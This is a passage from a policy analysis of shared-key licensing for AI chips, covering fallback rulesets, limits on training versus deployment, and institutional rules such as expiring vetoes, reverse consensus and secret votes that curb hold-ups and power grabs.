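Location checks have a similar problem and solution. Some designs lock a chip unless it gets a quick reply from a trusted server nearby, so the server's owner could disable the chip by not answering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests having chips trust servers run by several states. The chips could also send requests anonymously, so that a server's owner couldn't single out a particular chip.

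### A baseline nobody can take away

The same paper describes a "baseline ruleset" for chips whose licence or ruleset has expired. It compares this to a bill of rights, because the chips would always allow certain kinds of computing, whatever the keyholders wanted.

One part would let a chip do any work if it could confirm that it belonged to a small enough group of chips with a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would stop the owner from joining many groups into one large cluster. The size limit could match the largest group a criminal could assemble from unlocked chips anyway. For scale, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

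Sixteen chips are enough to run some very capable models and do a good deal of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. A usurper with 100,000 chips could divide them into 6,250 groups of 16 and run existing models on all of them. The slow connections between groups would hamper joint training, but the models could still exchange text, which takes very little bandwidth. An exemption based on each owner's total would prevent this, but a chip can't detect whether other groups have the same owner.

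The baseline must be hard to change, or the keyholders could remove it during a dispute. This also makes it hard to repair, so a loophole might last as long as the chip. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for the first generation of these chips, but they think a good one could replace the extension rule. They think it could also make major states more willing to accept a threshold without vetoes, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could let its chips fall back on the baseline. However, they doubt a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

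#### Approving a workload for good

The baseline could also include workloads that the keyholders had already signed as safe, such as a named model with named safeguards or a standard climate simulation. A later dispute could not stop an approved workload, such as the hospital's scan reader. If the keyholders approved most popular models this way, most of the chips that serve AI to the public could run without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one.

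Permanent approval assumes that the keyholders can recognise a safe model. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that a model's dangers may emerge long after its release. If the keyholders had irrevocably approved Fable 5 at its release, they couldn't have used the lock to stop it when researchers got past some of its safeguards days later. Also, if one state could approve models alone, it would soon have a list of approved models that suited its own plans.

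A usurper could run every approved model on every available chip. This would help them little if those models can only read scans, but a lot if they can write software, analyse intercepted messages and draft orders.

### Rules that can only loosen

Users might also worry that the keyholders will later demand more, such as reports on everything users run. A "ratchet" prevents this by allowing rules to become more permissive but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie point out that making updates optional could be enough, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom.

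Under a ratchet, permission is permanent once the keyholders grant it, so each keyholder can bargain over a workload only once. If the workload instead needs a new licence every three months, a keyholder has 20 chances to refuse over five years. Keyholders would probably demand more for permanent permission than for a three-month licence.

The drawback of a ratchet is that nobody can add a restriction when a new danger appears, or force owners to fix a security flaw. A usurper can keep using anything the rules have ever allowed. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider a ratchet mainly in a world where a serious AI accident has made governments very cautious. The first rules would ban all computing above a moderate limit, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Every approver could then demand something in return for each exception.

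A fixed limit on computing power also loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. Under a ratchet, nobody could lower the limit to compensate.

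### Separating research from deployment

The most direct way to raise F from 20 to 70 is to let existing models keep running and require consent only for research and training. In Aarne and Petrie's version, research chips would be subject to the full veto, while deployment chips would have a baseline that let them run models but not develop new ones.

Other proposals set similar limits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) design a "pause button" that would stop only training runs above a certain size. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let people keep using existing AI.

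Inspectors can already recognise training fairly well under laboratory conditions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software could distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work from the pattern of the current with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The probe would belong to the inspector, so the operator couldn't falsify its readings as easily as a report from the chip. Deliberately disguised training was sometimes harder to detect, and the method has not yet been tried on a whole cluster.

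But a model that can do AI research does it by running, as it works through ideas and writes code. Barnett warns that such models could drive rapid progress without any large training run, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect. To keep research off the deployment chips, inspectors would have to screen what people asked the models and what the models wrote. AI companies already screen for some kinds of misuse. Scher thinks that adding AI research would be fairly easy, but that proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered everything would be much harder.

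The split also doesn't prevent a power grab that needs no new models. A usurper could use the deployment chips for surveillance, propaganda or cyberattacks with the models already on them. A keyholder could also still hold research hostage, and a developer in a close race might care most about the 30 still at stake in the cluster.

### What a chip can't detect

This would all be easier if a chip could tell whether it was being used to run a hospital or a coup, but Aarne and Petrie explain why it probably can't. The chip would need a program that could decide, from technical information alone, whether any possible computation was dangerous, but misuse often depends on what people do with the result. They doubt that a chip could even tell that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. A model that searches phone records for fraud can use the same calculations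 to search them for dissidents. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that chips can't verify who really benefits from their computations.

Only people can judge whether a particular use of the chips is acceptable, and anyone with the authority to decide can demand something in return for approval. The fallback rules for when keyholders disagree can rely only on things a chip can check, such as cluster size, type of work or model identity. The designers therefore have to judge each thing the rules permit by the worst use somebody could make of it.

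Cloud companies have records of their customers, which chips lack. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, lists graded responses for cloud platforms. They could limit how fast a customer can use a model, suspend that customer, withdraw one version of a model or, in a catastrophe, shut down the platform. Four providers already offer parts of this. A provider could cut off a suspicious customer and leave the hospital alone, but it would then have the kind of power that shared keys are supposed to divide.

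A better option is to let the chips always run certain specialised models, which would protect users while hardly helping a usurper. Suppose a hospital's chips can always run one particular scan-reading model. The hospital would lose almost nothing in a dispute, and a general who seized its data centre could use it only to read scans. The chips would need a reliable way to identify the model, though, and Scher notes that the closest precedent, the technology meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

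### How generous should the fallback be?

To include this option in the example, suppose that of the 50 from existing models, 30 comes from specialised models and 20 from general-purpose ones.

| What continues without consent | F | A lone veto holder can expect | What a usurper could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | Nothing with these chips |
| Small clusters | 20 | 40 | Run general-purpose models on a few chips at a time |
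| Small clusters and specialised models | 50 | 25 | Little more than that |
| All existing models | 70 | 15 | Run general-purpose models on every chip |
| Everything under the old rules | 100 | 0 | Anything the old rules allow |

The third row looks like the best compromise, because it protects much of the legitimate use and gives a usurper little. The fourth row saves users another 20 but gives a usurper far more.

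A small increase in danger is enough to outweigh the work saved by a more generous fallback. Suppose all the locked chips in a country are worth 100 a month, and disputes interrupt them for one month every two years. A fallback that preserves 70 of that monthly value instead of 20 saves 50 per dispute, or 25 a year. If a successful grab would be as bad as losing the chips for a century, the loss would be 120,000. The more generous fallback is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about one in 5,000 to the yearly chance of a successful grab. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The calculation also leaves out patients who might die during a stoppage, and counting them would favour the more generous fallback.

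A strict fallback prevents little, however, while plotters can still find plenty of chips without locks. Millions of these chips exist now, and they will remain useful for running models long after developers switch to newer ones for training. The first locked chips could therefore have a generous baseline without adding much danger. Manufacturers could build a stricter baseline into each new generation as the unlocked chips wear out, because an unchangeable guarantee applies only to the chips that already have it.

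## Which other rules make a veto harder to sell?

A spare signature reduces what a single keyholder can demand for consenting, and a better fallback reduces what every keyholder can demand. Legislatures, courts and trade bodies have also tried changing what happens after someone refuses, or making it harder for the refuser to collect a payment. Most of these rules would protect the hospital from an ally that wants a tariff cut, but several would also help someone trying to seize power.

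### Refusals that expire

Britain's unelected House of Lords could once veto any bill. After it blocked the government's budget in 1909, the Parliament Act 1911 turned the veto into a power to delay, known as a suspensive veto, and a second Act shortened the delay in 1949. The elected House of Commons can now pass most bills without the Lords' consent if it approves them in two successive sessions of Parliament, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*. In practice, the Lords can delay these bills for about 13 months, and bills that deal only with tax and spending for one month.

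Apart from those money bills, only seven have become law this way. But the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) points out that the Lords often give way earlier because they know the Commons can override them, and that nobody can accurately count these cases.

A time limit on refusals would reduce what a keyholder could charge. Suppose a full licence adds 80 to a cluster's value over a 13-week term, and a refusal expires after two weeks. The user then has about 12 at stake, and a lone veto holder can expect about 6 instead of 40.

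Even a temporary refusal can be expensive, though. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that opening three months late would cost it about $178 million over its life. If a single veto holder could impose that delay, splitting the avoided loss equally would give the holder $89 million for approving on time.

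A delay can also stop something for good. The House of Commons twice backed a bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, by majorities of 55 and then 23, but members of the Lords kept debating it until the session ended in spring 2026. Supporters suggested using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again (ABC News, *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying*, 2026). Before they could, the Commons rejected a nearly identical bill in September by 286 votes to 270 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*, 2026). One member who switched sides said she had never been entirely comfortable with her earlier position. Giving people time to reconsider is a good reason for a delay, but in this case the delay had the same result as a veto.

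The obvious weakness is that a usurper can wait. The Parliament Acts deal with this by excluding any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so a government can't use them to postpone an election without the Lords' consent. A compute scheme could likewise let refusals expire for routine work but not for new surveillance or military uses. Somebody would then have to decide which requests were routine, and a usurper would try to control that person. (For the Parliament Acts, the Speaker of the Commons certifies that a bill meets the conditions.)

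A majority can also use this kind of rule to weaken the remaining limits. The Commons passed the 1949 Act under the 1911 procedure, without the Lords' consent. Britain's highest court upheld the Act in 2005, though several of the judges said that the Commons could not remove the five-year exclusion in the same way. The designers of a compute scheme should state in its rules that a refusal to change the expiry rule never expires, rather than leave the question to judges.

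### Silence as consent

Before the WTO, countries settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Adopting a panel's ruling required a consensus, so the losing country could block it. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (Palmeter and Mavroidis, 2012) describes how the WTO reversed this rule. Blocking a ruling now requires a consensus that includes the winner, so adoption is almost automatic.

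The WTO uses reverse consensus only for certain decisions, including the creation of panels, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. Appointments to the Appellate Body still need an ordinary consensus, so the United States could leave it without members by blocking them. A member that loses its veto over one decision may be able to use a veto over another just as effectively.

Copying the WTO's rule exactly would mean renewing a licence unless every keyholder objected. A usurper would then need only one friendly keyholder, as when a signature from any one of several states is enough. A milder version for nine keys would renew the licence unless four holders objected. Four refusals also stop a licence that requires six of nine signatures, but under the milder rule a lost key or a slow committee would no longer count against the user. An ally that wanted a tariff cut couldn't block renewal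 by claiming that its review was running late. It would have to sign an objection, which a court could later examine.

Chips can't easily apply this rule themselves, because a stolen chip in a shielded room would never receive the objections. One reason *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives for using licences is that states could deny them to chips that a government claims to have lost. States couldn't stop a chip this way if it ran until it received an objection. An office could collect the objections and issue a licence if there were too few, but then anyone with the office's signing key could license any cluster. It would be safer to give each keyholder a device that signs routine renewals automatically unless the keyholder stops it.

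Even then, if silence counts as consent, a usurper could prevent an objection by arresting a keyholder or cutting a telephone line on the day of the deadline. If four objections are needed and only four keyholders oppose the usurper, silencing one of them is enough. If consent requires a signature, the usurper has to steal the key or force the prisoner to sign.

### Volunteers with little to gain

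The internet's domain name system turns names into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that nobody can forge the answers. All the signatures ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the key, keeps copies in secure hardware in California and Virginia. Staff normally use it in a public ceremony four times a year, with at least three outside volunteers present to help unlock the hardware.

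Each site has seven of these volunteers, called trusted community representatives. California's seven each come from a different country, including Tanzania, Brazil and Iceland, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, they receive no salary, may have to pass a background check, and can't belong to an organisation that helps manage the root zone. They help activate the hardware, watch the staff follow a published script, and confirm that the ceremony went properly, but they don't decide which websites get an address.

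A volunteer like this has almost nothing to sell, because four others could attend instead and a refusal unrelated to the script would look odd on the live video. The spare volunteers matter at least as much as the neutrality, because a neutral keyholder with a veto has no reason to want a freeze but may still be willing to take money.

In 2020 ICANN showed that it could do a lot without the volunteers. When the pandemic prevented travel that April, four of the seven volunteers for one site sent their credentials to people in Los Angeles (Davies 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says the recipients were ICANN staff, and that they produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. Davies adds that the sites can operate in an emergency without the minimum number of volunteers, and that the deposit boxes of two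 volunteers who had resigned were drilled open.

So the volunteers can't hold the internet hostage, but they probably couldn't stop ICANN from misusing the key either. The system mainly aims to prevent secret misuse, because ICANN can replace the key once it knows someone has gained access. Detection alone would help much less against a general who has openly seized a data centre.

A similar scheme for AI chips could recruit technical experts with no stake in the industry, who would sign whenever inspectors certified that a cluster met agreed conditions. This fits Sastry and colleagues' view that holders of control rights should have an incentive to assess risk accurately. But under such a narrow test, the experts would also have to sign for a usurper who met the conditions. Letting them refuse whenever something looks like a coup would solve that problem, but it would also give a dishonest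 expert an excuse to refuse almost anything.

The usurper could also replace the experts. IANA limits mandatory retirement to one volunteer per scheduled ceremony, mainly to preserve experience. With quarterly renewals, the same limit would make a usurper who needed two new experts wait for a second renewal, but only if it also covered dismissals.

### Votes that nobody can prove

A secret ballot makes buying a vote risky because the buyer can't tell whether the seller kept the bargain. Before Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, landlords and employers could check how people had voted and reward or punish them.

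Signatures on an operating licence make a veto easier to sell, because each one proves who consented. To hide the votes, keyholders could enter them privately into a tamper-resistant machine that lets them change their votes until the deadline and then reveals only the result. Suppose a licence needs six of nine votes, and an ally offers to vote yes if the hospital's government cuts a tariff. If the licence is granted, that government can't tell whether the ally voted for it or whether the ally's vote was needed, so it would be foolish to concede much in exchange.

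This protection disappears when the ally has a veto, because the licence proves that the ally consented. It is also weak when plotters need only one more vote. If they hold five keys and bribe one outsider, they can promise to pay only if the licence is issued. The outsider they pay might not be the one who voted for it, but they would still have their licence. Secrecy is more useful against threats, because an outsider who promised a vote under duress can withhold it without the plotters knowing. If they have threatened several outsiders, they won't know whom to punish.

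Secret votes would make keyholders less accountable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions signatures from several governments as a way to ensure international accountability, but if votes were secret, nobody could tell which government had approved a dangerous project. Voters couldn't punish an opposition party that had sold its consent, and a prosecutor investigating a failed coup couldn't identify the outsider who had supplied the sixth vote. Nor could anyone check whether a keyholder treats similar requests alike. Publishing the votes a year later would restore some accountability, but a patient buyer could wait to see the vote before paying.

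The voting machine is also an attractive target. If the chips accept its signature as proof of the result, a usurper who controls the machine doesn't need any votes.

### Banning the payment

The World Court's 1948 opinion on UN membership gave nobody a way to overrule a state that attached unrelated conditions to its vote. *International Security Applications* suggests that states could commit to using chip controls only against genuine security threats, and write protections into their laws or constitutions. Such a commitment needs a court that can remedy refusals made for other reasons.

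American bankruptcy law makes a veto harder to sell. Creditors vote on a company's plan to reorganise its debts, and a judge can disregard a vote that a creditor did not cast in good faith. In 2009 the satellite television company DISH bought debt in DBSD, a satellite communications company with which it had a competing interest, and voted against DBSD's plan. DISH's internal documents showed that it wanted a blocking position to gain control of DBSD. The bankruptcy judge disregarded the vote, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2011.

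A court could treat a keyholder's refusal the same way if it found a demand for payment behind it. But the judge in DISH's case had the company's own documents, and a government is unlikely to hand over its cabinet papers, so the court would mostly catch keyholders who were careless about hiding the demand.

An effective ban on payments would also change which refusals happen. In the earlier example with a single veto holder and 80 at stake, if payments are legal, a holder that is indifferent to a lapse charges 40, while a rival that gains 30 from a lapse charges 55. If payments are illegal, the indifferent holder has no reason to refuse, and the user pays nothing. The rival still refuses, and the user loses all 80. A user who doesn't know which kind of holder it faces does better under the ban unless the chance of facing a rival is above about 62%. The ban looks worse for society, because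 a payment only transfers money while an unnecessary shutdown destroys value, so a ban works best when the keyholders are neutral.

A usurper would try to capture the court. If the court could count a bad-faith refusal as consent, plotters who held five of nine keys and needed six signatures would need only one ruling against an opposing keyholder. It is safer to let the court fine a keyholder or order its replacement, but never supply a signature. The hospital would then wait longer in cases where the court correctly found bad faith.

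### Holding each other's keys

Two allies could also each hold a key to the other's clusters, so that either could retaliate against a hold-up. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed such arrangements in a 1983 paper, *Credible Commitments*. A supplier may hesitate to build a special factory for one customer, who could later walk away or demand a lower price. The customer can reassure the supplier by giving it a "hostage", something the customer would lose by breaking the agreement. Companies that buy from each other can give each other this assurance. Williamson also advised choosing a hostage that is valuable to the giver but not to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it.

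A veto over someone else's chips is harder to sell when an ordinary ally holds the key, because the holder gains nothing by stopping the chips that its ally's hospital relies on. A commercial rival is a bad choice of key holder because it may benefit from the stoppage.

The bargaining model shows why the two sides need to have similar amounts at stake. Suppose both countries would lose 80 if their clusters stopped, and each is sure to answer a refusal with one of its own. Neither can extract anything, because a refusal would end up hurting both equally. Now suppose the smaller country uses AI less and would lose only 20. It can extract (80 − 20)/2 = 30 from the larger one, which can extract nothing in return. The smaller country could put up a deposit worth 60 to make the exchange fair, but then somebody would have to decide when a refusal was bad enough to forfeit it.

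Aarne and Petrie consider an exchange at an earlier stage, in which each bloc builds the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, so both have good reason to make the enclosures hard to open. They advise against exchanging the processors that enforce the rules, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. They also describe putting one processor from each bloc in every device and locking the device if their outputs don't match. This guards against a processor that permits too much, but a bloc could give itself a secret veto by hiding a flaw that makes its own processor's output differ at a convenient moment.

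Mutual exposure also discourages justified refusals. An ally that suspects the executive of planning a coup would have to risk its own clusters to withhold a signature. A usurper could threaten those clusters, and a cautious ally might decide that the evidence wasn't strong enough to justify refusing.

### A reserve

Countries with nuclear power stations similarly worry about losing their fuel supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor. Governments and private donors contributed about $150 million to set it up. A member state can buy from the bank at the market price if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply, it can't buy fuel elsewhere, and it meets the agency's inspection requirements. Because these conditions are written in advance, an unfriendly supplier has less chance to bargain over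 each request.

A compute reserve could reduce leverage in the same way. If it could do work worth 30 of the 80 at stake, a lone veto holder could expect 25 instead of 40. The reserve would have to exist before the dispute, because data centres take so long to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months to get running in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, excluding the initial planning and land permits. OpenAI got the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, which is still longer than four three-month licence terms.

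Uranium also keeps much longer than chips, which become outdated within a few years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month, so leaving one idle for a month could cost more than the whole fuel bank. A reserve would be more affordable if it normally ran work that could wait, such as scientific simulations, and freed capacity for hospitals in an emergency.

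Allies could agree to lend each other capacity instead, but most of them have little to spare. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5%. If the United States were the keyholder refusing to sign, the others would struggle to replace even a modest share of the lost capacity.

A reserve is useless in a dispute if it needs signatures from the same keyholders. If it doesn't need them, a usurper who has failed to unlock the main clusters can try the reserve next. Keeping the machines abroad and accepting only specified jobs, such as reading hospital scans, would be one precaution. The reserve's manager could still refuse to run a job without getting something in return, so the reserve would need its own protection against hold-up.

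### Nine keys and three events

Suppose the nine-key country applies these rules together. A licence needs six of the nine signatures. Without a licence, the chips can still run specialised models and small clusters, which preserves 50 of the clusters' value of 100.

In the first event, the executive, the company and the legislative majority try to seize power. In the second, one ally demands a trade concession. In the third, the opposition, the court-appointed trustee and both allies, who each hold one key, jointly refuse to sign until the government repeals an emergency law.

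| Added rule | Executive grab | Ally's trade demand | Joint refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals expire | Much worse: the plotters wait | Helps a little | Ends the stoppage |
| Silence counts as consent | Worse: plotters can silence objectors | Helps if others are slow to sign | No effect if all four object |
| Neutral trustee with a narrow test | Harder to bribe, but may have to sign | Helps a little | May supply the sixth signature |
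| Secret votes | Helps against threats, less against bribes | Makes consent harder to sell | Hides who refused |
| Ban on payments, with a court | Helps unless plotters capture the court | Helps | Helps only if the refusers want a payoff |
| Mutual exposure | Worse: allies fear retaliation | Helps if exposure is equal | Makes the allies hesitate |
| Reserve compute | Worse if plotters can use it | Helps a little | Reduces the damage |

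#### The executive's grab

The plotters have five signatures and need one more. Under the earlier assumption that each outsider has a 10% chance of giving in, the grab succeeds 34% of the time. If secret votes and a ban on payments cut each outsider's chance to 5%, the grab succeeds 19% of the time. But if refusals expire and five signatures are then enough, the plotters always succeed if they can hold on until the deadline. A delay would help only if something could stop them in the meantime, such as an election or a court ruling.

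The guaranteed baseline gives the plotters scan readers and small clusters whether or not they get the sixth signature.

#### The ally's trade demand

The ally holds one of nine keys, and only six signatures are needed. Its refusal matters only if at least three of the other eight signatures are also missing. If each is missing 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of that is about 4%. If half of those missing signatures are due to slow committees and lost keys, counting silence as consent lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

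That is a small gain, because the spare signatures had already removed most of the threat. The same rule would also let a usurper benefit from arresting a keyholder. The case for extra protection is much stronger where every signature is essential, as it would be if major states each insisted on a veto.

#### The joint refusal

Four keyholders refuse, leaving five signatures, and the clusters fall back to the baseline. The hospital can still read scans, but the AI developers lose most of their work.

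If none of the outsiders gives in, the signatures are the same as in the first event. A rule based only on the number of signatures or the length of the dispute therefore can't distinguish the two events. If it allows five signatures to restart the clusters after a month, it will end an unjustified freeze, but it will also allow a coup to succeed.

Even a neutral trustee doesn't automatically solve this. If the trustee has to sign whenever the safety inspections are in order, the government gets its sixth signature and the joint refusal fails, but the plotters in the first event would get their sixth signature too. The trustee's test has to include something that differs between the two events. This should be a public fact the trustee can check, such as whether the government has postponed an election or defied a final court ruling. The trustee would sign unless one of those things had happened.

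This would protect the government from a joint refusal over an ordinary law that the outsiders disliked, but the outsiders could still stop a government that cancelled an election. It would not stop plotters from using the clusters to prepare in secret before taking any public step. Letting the trustee act on suspicion might catch them earlier, but the other three refusers could then stop the clusters whenever they persuaded the trustee that an unpopular law was the start of a coup.
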